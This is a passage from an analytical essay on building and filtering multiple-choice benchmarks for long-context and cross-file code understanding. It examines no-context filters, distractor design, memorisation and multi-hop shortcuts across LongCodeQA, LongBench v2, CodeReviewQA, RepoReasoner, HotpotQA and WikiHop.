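The drawback is that the model writes the distractors without the code that would suggest plausible wrong answers. Suppose the timeout question had started as an issue, and a developer had explained that the third attempt waits 20 seconds because the timeout of 5 doubles each time. A model could write the correct answer from that explanation. But without the default of 30 in config.py, it couldn't offer 30 or 120 to catch a reader who misses the override. It would have to invent generally plausible wrong answers, which another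 model can use the same general knowledge to reject. It also couldn't check that they are wrong, since the code may do things that nobody mentioned in the thread.

The user who opened an issue often says what they expected to happen, and this would make a good distractor because it is a mistake someone actually made. The prompt doesn't tell the model to use it, though, and the mistake may involve only one file. The prompt's examples of suitable subjects include the behaviour of a function and the purpose of a variable, both of which can often be worked out from a single file. Neither filter checks how many files a question needs.

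Rando and colleagues checked 54 of the final questions by hand, nine from each of six size ranges, and judged that 52 required in-depth research in the repository. With a sample that small, the true share of questions that don't require it could be as high as about 13%. The bigger problem is that they judged what it takes to work out the answer, when a model only has to pick it from four options.

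### Scores by repository size

The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the ten models that Rando and colleagues tested, each with the full repository in its prompt.

| Size in tokens | Questions | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 113 | 72.6 | 66.4 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| 64K | 76 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 65.8 |
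| 128K | 92 | 78.3 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| 256K | 65 | 72.3 | 63.1 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| 512K | 47 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 68.1 | – | 70.2 |
| 1M | 50 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 69.8 | – | 40.0 |

Apart from Qwen's sharp drop at 1 million tokens, repository size makes surprisingly little difference to LongCodeQA scores. GPT-4.1 did best on the largest repositories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the bug-fixing half of LongCodeBench fell from 29% at 32,000 tokens to 3% at 256,000, while its LongCodeQA score rose by a point. The comparison is rough, because a bug fix has to pass every test and because each size range has its own repositories and questions. But we would expect flat scores if models answer many of the LongCodeQA questions without finding the relevant code.

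Rando and colleagues also split each size range by average file length. In five of the six ranges, Gemini 2 Flash did better on repositories with longer files, which surprised them because longer files tend to be more complex. But at a given total size, a repository with longer files has fewer of them, so a model has fewer places to look and perhaps fewer connections to make between files.

### What a no-context filter gets wrong

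A no-context filter discards some questions that truly need the repository, because a model can guess the right answer. With four options, one run removes about 25% of these questions through lucky guesses. If the filter runs three times and discards a question after any correct answer, it removes 58% of them, since the chance of three wrong guesses in a row is 0.75³, or 42%.

The filter also lets through some questions that a model can often answer without the repository. If the model gets such a question right 70% of the time, the question has a 30% chance of passing a single run.

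A better filter runs the test several times, shuffles the options each time, and discards a question only when the number of correct answers reaches a threshold. Ovcharov's filter for the Ukrainian law questions did this with eight orders and a threshold of five. The next table shows how many questions different rules would keep out of 100 good ones and 100 leaky ones. The model answers each good question correctly with probability 0.25, by guessing, and each leaky one with probability 0.7.

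| Rule | Good questions kept | Leaky questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| One run, discard if correct | 75 | 30 |
| Three runs, discard if any is correct | 42 | 3 |
| Eight runs, discard at five or more correct | 97 | 19 |
| Eight runs, discard at four or more correct | 89 | 6 |
| Twenty runs, discard at nine or more correct | 96 | fewer than 1 |

Running each question eight times and removing it if the model answers correctly at least four times catches nearly as many leaky questions as the strict three-run rule and keeps twice as many good ones. Milder leaks are harder to catch. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 36% chance of being kept under the eight-run rule, and a 25% chance even under the twenty-run rule.

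These figures assume that every run is a fresh guess. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information, so the order of the options has to change between runs. Even then, the model may prefer one option for its content, wherever it appears in the list. For a question that does need the repository, that option will be the correct one by chance about a quarter of the time, and the question will be removed however many runs there are.

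Using several models helps, because they don't all favour the same options when they guess. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, had three models attempt 1,604 questions without the documents, and removed a question only if at least two of them chose the correct answer. On four-option questions, if the models guessed independently, this rule would discard 16% of the good questions and keep 22% of the leaky ones. But the models in *RECON* could also abstain, which should reduce lucky guesses.

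A filtering model's score on the remaining questions is not evidence that the filter worked. *RECON* describes such scores as biased downward by construction. In LongCodeQA, GPT-4o's score on the remaining questions in the filtering run is zero by definition, because every question it answered correctly in that run was removed.

There is better evidence in the scores that Rando and colleagues recorded with the repository, before and after the last filter. All seven models they tested both times did worse afterwards, by 7 to 19 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, fell from 83.4% to 66.0% on the largest repositories. This sets a minimum on how much the filter removed. If it removed a share d of the questions, and Gemini had answered every one of those correctly, then

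0.834 = d + (1 − d) × 0.660,

which gives d = 51%. If Gemini had missed some of them, d would have to be larger still.

Lucky guesses on good questions would account for only about 25%. So many leaky questions must have passed the first filter, in which the model judged whether it needed the repository, and some probably passed the second too. If the leaky questions were of the 70% kind, they would have made up more than half of the pool at that stage, and about a third of the surviving questions would still be leaky.

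The filter did improve the distractors in one respect. On every surviving question, GPT-4o failed to choose the correct answer without the repository and presumably chose a distractor instead. Some of those choices were random, but others show that the distractor is plausible to a model that relies on general knowledge. These are targeted distractors, produced by selection rather than design. However, they were selected using GPT-4o, so a model that knows more may rule them out.

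### Newer models without the code

Shi et al. (2026), in *Seeing is Coding*, gave GPT-5.1 the LongCodeQA questions and options without any code, and it scored 81.5%. None of the ten models that Rando and colleagues tested scored that high in any size range, even when given the whole repository. The usual correction for guessing lowers 81.5% to 75%. By this simple estimate, GPT-5.1 could answer about three quarters of the questions without guessing, even though those GPT-4o answered correctly had already been removed.

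Shi et al. attribute the score to memorisation, which is plausible because the issues were public and the developers' replies contain the answers. A newer model may have trained on threads that were not in GPT-4o's training data, or may have memorised more of them. The score could also reflect greater programming knowledge or a better ability to spot an odd option. A filter that used GPT-4o could not detect these advantages, and Ovcharov's filtered law questions failed against GPT-5.6 in the same way.

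To prevent models from answering from memory, Shi et al. built a replacement from 35 repositories created after August 2025, later than the training data of any model they tested. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,000 candidate questions. Three doctoral students with programming experience checked them one by one until they had 200 that all three agreed required the code and had exactly one correct option.

The seven models scored between 37% and 48% without the code and between 73% and 84% with it. With 200 questions, luck is unlikely to explain even the lowest score without the code. The models can't have memorised these repositories, so the points above chance must come mostly from general knowledge or from clues in the questions and options. Three careful people had agreed every time that the code was necessary, which suggests that human judgement can't replace testing models without the code. The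 replacement also lacks LongCodeQA's main feature, long context, because its code averages only about 1,300 tokens per question.

Small models can beat chance on the original questions too. *SWE-Pruner* (2026), which presents a tool for trimming code before a model reads it, reports LongCodeQA results for two. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 38.4% without the code and 54.1% with it, and Seed-Coder-8B scored 37.5% and 49.1%. The percentages correspond to fractions of about 112 questions, so they probably come from the smallest repositories. Seeing the whole repository raised these models' scores by only 12 to 16 points. When the tool cut the code to about a fourteenth of its length, Qwen's score rose to 59.5%.

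Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?*, instead compressed the code by turning it into images. On the repositories of 1 million tokens, a model with eight billion parameters scored 72% using about an eighth as many tokens as the text, and one with nine billion scored 70% using about a twelfth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 69.8% on the full text. Zhong and colleagues attribute their results to the images preserving the layout of the code. But small models would also do well on a benchmark where much of the score doesn't depend on the code, and there are only 50 questions in this range.

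In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options but kept the code. On the smallest repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% when it chose among shuffled options and 42.5% when it wrote its own answer and a second model judged it. A model that knew 42.5% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options should score about 57%, so guessing leaves more than 23 points of the difference unexplained.

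Maharaj and colleagues conclude that models rely on recognising answers rather than working them out from the code. The judge may also have been strict, and some questions may be too vague to answer without seeing the options. Shuffling the options seems to have had much less effect. Their abstract mentions substantial drops from shuffling, but GPT-4o scored only 2 to 4 points lower than Rando and colleagues had reported, and Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly higher.

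### Questions written by people

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) had people write the questions instead for *LongBench v2*, a benchmark of 503 four-option questions about long material of many kinds. Fifty of the questions are about code repositories, with a median length of 167,000 words. The writers were 97 students and graduates, the largest group in computer science. They uploaded material they had read or used, then supplied a question, four options, the correct answer and the evidence for it. A repository question had to require careful reading of several parts of the code or a deep understanding of it. One asks how to change part of Megatron-LM, a framework for training language models, so that two of its features work together.

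Someone who has used a repository can build a distractor from code that competes with the answer, which GPT-4 couldn't do from an issue thread. But Bai and colleagues don't seem to require this. They say distractors should stop a model from guessing the answer from patterns in the options. The design principles on the main page of their annotation site are about the questions, which should avoid large counts, simple look-ups, specialist knowledge and artificial difficulty. The principles don't require wrong options to match particular mistakes.

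Each question then went through two reviews. First, three language models tried to answer it using the documents, and if all three succeeded, the writer had to revise it. Next, one of 24 expert reviewers tried to answer it using search tools and checked the answer key against the evidence. The question went back to the writer if the reviewer found the key wrong or answered correctly within three minutes. Writers could revise a question up to five times and earned 100 yuan only if it passed. They earned another 50 yuan if at least two of the three models failed and the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes. An unclear question could earn that bonus as easily as a hard one, so the reviewer's check was important for catching unclear questions.

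The model review rarely rejects a good question by accident, because three blind guesses are all correct only once in 64 times. It can also let easy questions through, since a question that each model answers correctly 70% of the time still passes about two times in three. The models had the documents, so the review measured difficulty but did not measure whether the questions could be answered without them.

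Bai and colleagues ran a no-context test after the benchmark was finished. The table shows the results for the 50 repository questions, in per cent.

| Model | With the repository | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 34 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 46 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 22 |
| GLM-4-9B | 28 | 34 |

Human experts scored 44% on the same questions. This is a weak estimate of the best humans could do, because the experts could give up after 15 minutes, typically spent about six, and earned a flat 25 yuan per review. Removing questions they had solved quickly also lowered their score slightly.

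GPT-4o gained 22 points from reading the repositories, which is good evidence that it used them. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the repositories in training, but the no-context scores neither establish this nor rule it out. Someone guessing blindly on 50 questions gets 34% or more about one time in ten, and the 38% is the highest of five results. All five models are also from 2024, and LongCodeQA passed a no-context test with a model of that generation but failed badly with GPT-5.1.

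The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a Korean open-weight model, reports that four large open-weight models score between 61% and 65% on LongBench v2 when given the documents, above the 53.7% that human experts reached on the full benchmark. The A.X K2 team also found a fault that the original reviews had missed. Bai and colleagues say that all their data is in English, but 87 of the 503 questions come with material that contains Chinese characters, some of it in code comments. The team removed those questions for every model, including 40% of the repository questions. On the 30 repository questions that remain, a model without the code would have to score at least 43% to be significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level.

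## CodeReviewQA and RepoReasoner: wrong options computed from code and execution

For SWE-QA, LongCodeQA and LongBench v2, a language model or a person decided what a plausible wrong answer would look like. CodeReviewQA and RepoReasoner rely more on computation. CodeReviewQA uses similarity measures to make wrong options easier or harder to reject, and RepoReasoner runs the code to find out which answers are wrong.

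*CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is about code review, in which developers comment on a colleague's code before it becomes part of a project. The comments can be indirect, as when one reviewer wrote, "Huh, would be nice if the path was just naturally serializable," and left the code's author to work out what to change. Lin, Liu and colleagues collected 900 comments from 199 repositories in nine programming languages, along with the code before and after the author responded. They kept only 13% of the candidates they checked by hand.

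CodeReviewQA discarded comments that couldn't be understood from the attached piece of code alone. A model therefore has to connect each comment only to that piece, so the benchmark doesn't test understanding across files, although a cross-file test could borrow its methods.

### Three questions about each comment

Lin and colleagues ask up to three questions about each comment. The type question asks whether the reviewer wants the author only to add lines, only to delete lines, or to modify the code. The location question asks which lines to change and offers four sets of line numbers. The fix question asks which of four revised versions of the code the reviewer wants. Deletions have no fix question, which leaves 756 fix questions.

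CodeReviewQA put each question to a model in every possible order of its options, 6 runs for three options and 24 for four. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it had no room to reason, and it got credit only if it chose the correct option in every run. CodeReviewQA gives the chance of earning credit on a four-option question by guessing as (1/4)²⁴, which is practically zero.

That assumes a fresh guess each time. As with repeated no-context runs, shuffling doesn't help if a model favours one option for its content.

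In the type question, the correct answer is "modify the code" for 721 of the 900 comments, so a model that always chose it would score 80.1%. The best of the 72 models scored 79.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that most small models are already competent at this task, and find it interesting that Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored only 68.4%. Perhaps the small models mostly choose "modify", while Llama chooses the other types more often and is sometimes wrong. When the prompt included two worked examples, both modifications, Llama's score rose to 76.9%. Scores for each type of change would show whether this explanation is right, but the published results give only totals.

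### Overlap between sets of lines

For the location question, every option contains the same number of lines, so the length of an option gives nothing away. Lin and colleagues control the difficulty with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of lines that two sets share by the number of lines that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap measure is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. The easy version uses sets with as little overlap as possible, and the hard version uses sets with as much as possible. For the comment about serializable paths, the correct answer is lines 5, 6 and 8.

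| Version | Distractors | Similarity of each to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 7, 9 / 9, 10, 11 | 0 |
| Hard | 1, 5, 6 / 3, 5, 6 / 3, 5, 8 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A model that has found only line 5 can answer the easy version, because no other option contains that line. In the hard version every option contains it, so the model has to identify the other lines too. The added difficulty may not be interesting, because the change to line 8 only replaces a closing square bracket with a round one. A model could understand what the reviewer wants and still not treat the bracket as part of the change.

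CodeReviewQA sensibly maximises the overlap among all four options, not just between each distractor and the key. This guards against the leak that SWE-QA's prompts encourage, in which the key is the option most like all the others. Some of that leak remains in this example. Line 5 appears in all four options, line 6 in three, and lines 3 and 8 in two each. Someone who looks for the most common lines can narrow the choice to the key and the option 3, 5, 6, which gives a 50% chance of being right.

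The method also can't distinguish easy from hard when the key is a single line, because every other single line has a similarity of 0 to it. The statistics on the size of the changes imply that this applies to nearly half of the questions, if not more.

### Replacing the most surprising element

For the fix question, Lin and colleagues take the author's actual revision and introduce an error in one place. They choose the place with a second language model, Codestral-22B. Given the original code and the comment, the model assigns each token in the revision a probability based on everything before it. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 has 3. They then average the surprisal over each code element, such as a name or an operator, so an element made of those two tokens would score 2 bits.

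Codestral then fills in a blank where the element with the highest average used to be. The researchers set it to produce unusual words, and it continues until there are six different replacements. A program converts each damaged version and the key into vectors, or lists of numbers, and compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The three versions closest to the key become the hard distractors, and the three farthest from it become the easy ones. People then check that no distractor means the same as the key.

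The idea is that models are most likely to go wrong where the correct code is hardest to predict. But code can be hard to predict for trivial reasons, such as an arbitrary name. In the example about serializable paths, the procedure replaced the module name `iree_artifacts`. The easy distractors have `struct_lucule`, `assertTrue_localhost` and `indexChat_retry` in its place, and the hard ones have `View_DEF`, `develop_weight` and `register_access`. None of these names makes a tempting wrong answer. Every option also shows the old line, which contains `iree_artifacts`, so a model can answer correctly without reading the comment, by choosing the only option that keeps the name.

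In another example with the same weakness, a reviewer asks the author to write out a list of Python versions in full and suggests adding version 3.11. All four options do both and differ only in whether `=`, `>=`, `<=` or `!=` follows the list's name. Only `=` creates a list, so the question tests elementary Python, and a model that misunderstood the reviewer could still answer it.

The method can produce a good targeted distractor, although no step is designed to do so. In an example reserved for prompts, a reviewer objects that the terms in a list called `FutureTerms` are not about the future, "so we need a better name". The options rename the list `ThisTerms`, `NotTerms`, `futureTerms` and `betterTerms`. A model that copies the reviewer's words without understanding them would tend to pick `betterTerms`.

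Lin and colleagues report no test in which models saw the options without the comment. Such a test would show how many of the 756 fix questions resemble the first two examples rather than the third.

### What "hard" measures

The table gives scores in per cent for six of the 72 models, all released by March 2025 and now far behind the best.

| Model | Location, easy | Location, hard | Fix, easy | Fix, hard |
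|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| gemma-2-9b | 59.2 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| phi-4 (15B) | 50.9 | 44.8 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| gemma-2-27b | 70.1 | 58.7 | 76.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.7 | 69.0 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.2 | 58.3 | 97.1 | 90.9 |

Models score lower on the hard versions, usually by 5 to 12 points. The true effect on the location questions is probably larger, because the change can matter only when the correct answer has more than one line. If single-line questions are equally difficult in both versions, Llama's overall loss of 5.7 points means a loss of about 11 points on the multi-line questions.

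The six models rank in the same order on the easy and hard versions of each question. We would expect this if the hard versions require the same skill with more precision. If they required a deeper understanding of the reviewer's intention, some models that did well on the easy versions should have fallen behind others.

*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) also provides direct evidence that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what code does. Kapoor and Khan wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and paired almost every correct function with four copies that each contained one small bug. Then 24 search systems, nearly all of which compare vectors, ranked the code by how well it matched each description. The best system always placed the correct function in the top ten but put it first only 33.1% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the five versions at random. *ExecRetrieval*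 compares descriptions with code, whereas CodeReviewQA compares code with code, but in both cases similarity may reflect wording more than behaviour.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the rule about option order. A model that chose the correct option 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 24 runs right on only 48% of the questions. This makes one finding hard to interpret. When the strongest model of each size reproduced the author's fix exactly, it still often failed at least one multiple-choice question about the same comment, at rates from 49% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the fixes, but the smallest model may simply be unable to answer consistently across 24 orders.

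### Files that a test really calls

The questions in *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) do require connecting code across files. The work began with 100 Python projects, many of them scientific, and ran their test suites. A test is a short function that calls part of a project and checks the result against an expected value. Only 15 projects passed all their tests and produced usable records, and 14 of them supplied the final questions.

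The tests run under pytest, a testing tool. A pytest add-on, built with a tracing library called hunter, records every function call, including the file it comes from and the file it goes to. This produces a list of the files that the test used, in order. The trace contains information that a syntax tree lacks. In the Matplotlib example from SWE-QA, a trace would show which of the nine methods named `get_size` the layout code called.

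In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the model sees a test and a pool of files and has to list the files that the test calls. This task has 169 questions. The number of correct files varies, and the model may name as many as it likes instead of choosing among four options. Each file in the pool is both something to read and a possible answer.

Wang and colleagues fill a pool of 20,000 tokens with called files and other files drawn at random from the same repository. The called files make up a quarter or half of the pool, or all of it in an oracle setting.

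They score the lists by precision, the share of listed files that are correct, and recall, the share of called files that appear in the list. If a test calls five files and a model's list has three files, two of them correct, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/5. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.5 here.

| Model | Precision, half called | Recall, half called | Precision, all called | Recall, all called |
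|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.6 | 37.2 | 91.3 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 95.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 81.4 | 31.8 | 91.2 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 47.5 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.1 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 19.6 |

The larger models usually name correct files but miss more than half of the ones they should name. Wang and colleagues think that the models find the files that a test imports directly and fail to follow the calls further. This is plausible, and scores broken down by the number of hops could confirm it. Irrelevant files are not the main obstacle, since removing them hardly improves recall for most models and slightly lowers it for DeepSeek-R1. (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B does badly for a different reason. In the pools where half the files are called, nearly all of its errors are empty or unreadable answers.)

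A program that ignores the test and names every file in the pool would have an F1 score of 67% when the test calls half the files, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The best model's F1 score was 50.5%. When the test calls every file, the program would score 100%, and the best model scored 66.3%. The models may therefore understand more than their scores suggest but name too few files.

This comparison assumes that the pool contains all the called files. The paper says so when it describes the task, but in describing the experiments it says that the pool contains a subset of them. If some are missing, a model can't reach full recall by choosing from the pool, and the low recall is partly due to the design.

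The random files are also weak distractors. Most of them probably have nothing to do with the test, so a model can reject them by their names. Better distractors would be a file that the test imports but never calls, or a file whose method has the right name but doesn't run. A model that only follows imports or matches names would pick these. The trace could show that they are wrong as easily as it does for the random files.

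### Predicting the output

For RepoReasoner's other task, Wang and colleagues hide the expected value in a test assertion and ask the model to supply it. One test, from a climate modelling library, creates a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks its shape, which should be (90, 180, 1). A model that read only the test would probably answer (90, 180), since the third number comes from code in other files.

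DeepSeek-R1 had the best score on the 858 questions, 69.1%, when it received the code of the called files and nothing irrelevant. With five attempts at each question, it was correct at least once 80.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning across files is hard for models even when they don't have to find the files.

Some failures have other causes. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model that writes abc instead of 'abc' gets no credit. Such formatting problems account for 35.3% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-14B, but far fewer of those made by its coding version. A file that the answer depends on may also be missing, since a record of function calls will probably omit a file that only defines constants, like config.py in the timeout example.

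Other answers are too easy to guess. Programmers often store the expected result in a variable and compare the output with it, and RepoReasoner accepts the variable's name as a correct answer. In one test the accepted answer is `expected`, a variable defined a few lines earlier in the same function. A model can guess this from how programmers usually write tests, without opening another file. Mixing names and values makes guessing easier in this case, although Wang and colleagues argue that it discourages guessing.

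*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) avoids this problem in RepoReason, a similar benchmark that is easily confused with RepoReasoner. It replaces variable names with the values they hold and rejects any question whose answer is still only a name. The tested models work as agents that can search and read the whole repository. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 67.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 56.9%.

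Their examples of failure would make good distractors. In one, an agent had to list the paths of at most two steps between points in a network. It listed the paths correctly but ignored the limit and included paths of three and four steps. In another, the agent overlooked that a function sorts its input before grouping it, so it reported two groups instead of one. Each wrong answer is what the program would return if one detail, the limit or the sort, were missing.

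### Rewriting to prevent recall

The projects in both benchmarks are public, so a model may have memorized the expected values during training. To counter this, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tests with new inputs, leaving the project's own code unchanged. They ran each rewritten test, and when the assertion failed, the same model replaced the expected value with the one the code had produced.

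The table shows the scores in per cent. The last column shows how many percentage points the score fell when a search program selected 10,000 tokens of code for the model instead of the trace.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Loss | Loss with searched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6 | 58.8 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 58.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
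| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.8 | 42.0 | 8.8 | 1.3 |

Wang and colleagues take the loss as evidence that all the models rely partly on memory. But they also asked the rewriting model for a more complex test that considered edge cases and different types of data, so the rewritten questions may just be harder.

The last column supports that explanation, because the loss almost disappears when a search program picks the files. If the loss came from memory, it should be about as large in that case, and perhaps larger, since a model that remembers an answer doesn't need the right files to produce it. This isn't conclusive, because seeing the right code might also help a model remember.

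Li and colleagues control the difficulty somewhat better. They change the names, constants and inputs in each test, but the rewritten test must still call the same library functions in the same order. DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus scored 73.15% on the original tests and 60.96% on the rewritten ones. They also report a "memorisation rate" of 10.71%, the share of tests that the model passed in the original version but failed in the rewritten one. These results can't describe the same set of tests, because a fall of 12.19 points requires the model to go from passing to failing on at least 12.19% of them.

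In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) address difficulty more directly. They made one small change to a short program, such as turning `<` into `<=` or 1 into 0, and asked models for the new output. Among the changes that altered the output, they chose the one that kept the set of executed lines most similar to the original program's.

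Another approach is to change how the code looks but not what it does. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a system that does this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks. The system rewords the bug description, renames the repository, its folders and its functions, and substitutes equivalent code. It then translates the model's fix back so that the original tests can score it. Because the program behaves the same way, the calculation gets no harder, although unfamiliar names may make the code harder to read. Wang and colleagues suspect that changing the inputs isn't enough, and suggest restructuring functions as a next step.

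### From wrong to tempting

Running the code can prove that an option is wrong. Kapoor and Khan show why this is useful. They first asked versions of Claude Sonnet to write functions with deliberate bugs. Of 400 supposedly buggy functions, 127 passed all their tests. In 40 of those cases, the model's own note on the bug described the code as "actually correct". Kapoor and Khan then banned alternative algorithms, allowed only six kinds of small edit, and switched to GPT-5.4. After that, only 3 of 4,112 functions passed all their tests.

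The proof applies only to that run. A file that one test doesn't call may be essential when an input changes or a connection fails, so the question has to be about what happens in this test, not what the function depends on in general. In CodeReviewQA, people confirm that the fixes are wrong, which is slower but can cover behaviour that no test exercises.

Neither method shows that a wrong option will attract a model that skipped a file, and names like `View_DEF` and randomly chosen files probably won't.

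Yang and colleagues come closer, because their method predicts a particular wrong answer. A model that recognises a familiar program but overlooks an edit to it will give the original program's output, which they call reversion. On common list-processing functions, older models often reverted, while the newest reasoning models of early 2025 almost never did and were nearly always correct. The programs are single functions, and the models wrote their answers without seeing options, but the same idea would work for multiple-choice questions about several files.

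A question writer could remove one file's contribution, run the program again and use the new output as a distractor. In the timeout example, deleting the override in job.py gives the distractor 120. The writer could check this distractor by running the partial-context test without job.py and counting how many more models choose 120 than when they see all three files.

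## HotpotQA and WikiHop: when wrong candidates fail to force a second step

The practice of hiding a file to see whether a model needed it predates these code benchmarks. Researchers developed it between 2018 and 2020 on questions about Wikipedia, after finding that models could answer many supposedly multi-hop questions in a single hop. Anyone who writes cross-file questions still needs these tests, even though the models of those years are obsolete.

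Two datasets from 2018, WikiHop and HotpotQA, began this line of work. WikiHop has more than 40,000 questions, each of which names an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer". A model gets several Wikipedia documents and a list of candidate answers, and has to pick the candidate that fits. The wrong candidates are distractors, like the wrong options in SWE-QA. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions and no options. A model gets ten paragraphs and usually answers by copying a few words from one of them. The question writer worked from two of the paragraphs, and a search program picked the other eight as distractors because they share words with the question.

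Like a targeted wrong option, a distractor passage should offer an answer that looks right to a model that skipped a document. A passage that doesn't do this only adds to the amount of text the model has to read.

### Matching the type of answer

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a small network on WikiHop's questions and candidates without the documents. It chose the correct candidate 59.7% of the time. Three recent systems that did read the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%.

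One likely reason is answer-type matching, which means ruling out candidates that are the wrong kind of thing. One WikiHop question asks for Navarro's employer, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only organisation among the candidates. A model can choose it by knowing what an employer is, without knowing anything about Navarro.

This test was harder for a dataset to pass than the no-context tests of LongCodeQA. GPT-5.1 answered those questions using only its earlier training, whereas Chen and Durrett's network was trained on WikiHop's own training questions, so it could also learn accidental patterns, such as which answers tend to go with which relations.

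Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by mixing each correct answer with nine entities drawn at random from the paragraphs. Their network scored 68.0% without the paragraphs, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two models given the paragraphs scored 68.8% and 70.0%, so the paragraphs improved accuracy very little. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that random entities are weaker distractors than those a careful writer would choose.

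Adding more random options lowered every model's score, but the network that wasn't given the paragraphs still did about as well as the others. This makes sense if most of the extra options are of the wrong type. When a question asks for a city, a model can eliminate a film title without reading the paragraphs.

Answer types are easy to control in code questions. If a question asks which exception a function raises, every option should be an exception. The timeout question does this, since all four options are plausible numbers of seconds.

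Chen and Durrett also tested for shortcuts in the text. They had a model score each sentence independently and counted the result as correct if the top-scoring sentence contained the answer. Their better version succeeded on 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with about 6% for picking sentences at random. One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended steps lead from the family to the Oberoi Group, then to Delhi. But the sentence about the Oberoi Group mentions a hotel company and its head office, so it matches the question well enough for a model to skip the first step. The test can overstate the problem, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model didn't have to choose among them.

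### One paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that had to produce the answer itself but could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, each time producing an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score.

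This model reached an F1 of 67.1, which measures the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the correct one. The best published system at the time scored 69.8. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in Congo protects. One of the two paragraphs needed to answer it identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer without reading about the reserve. Even when Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting with the question word, the model scored 52.1.

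People could also answer questions without one of the two paragraphs they were meant to need. Min and colleagues tested this on 200 bridge questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that the other describes. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Another group, who saw the paragraph with the answer but not the other needed one, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why people could answer without both paragraphs.

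| Reason | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | The city of a psychologist's university, with several universities in the passages | 27 |
| The distractor passages are weak | The government post of an actress, with only one such actress in the passages | 35 |
| Part of the question is enough | The founder of a company, with a long description of him that a reader can ignore | 26 |
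| The question has only one step | The release date of an album | 8 |
| The answer is wrong or ambiguous | – | 4 |

Better distractor passages could fix only the 35 questions in the second row. Another 34 are flawed in the question itself, so a model can answer them from one paragraph no matter what other paragraphs it sees. The same limit applies to code. No wrong option could make a reader of the original timeout question open config.py.

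Comparison questions, about a fifth of HotpotQA's validation set, required a second step more often. To say which of two writers was born first, a model usually needs both dates, and the single-paragraph model was close to chance on such questions. A code benchmark could ask which of two functions waits longer, although a blind guess would be right half the time.

To repair that 35% of questions, Min and colleagues looked for distractor passages that would mislead their model. For each question, they took the 50 best search results and kept the eight that the model rated most likely to contain the answer. In a second version, they first restricted the search results to passages about the same type of entity as the needed paragraphs. They tested the original model on the new passages, then trained another copy on passages chosen the same way.

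| Passages in the test | F1, original training | F1, trained on chosen passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 59.1 |
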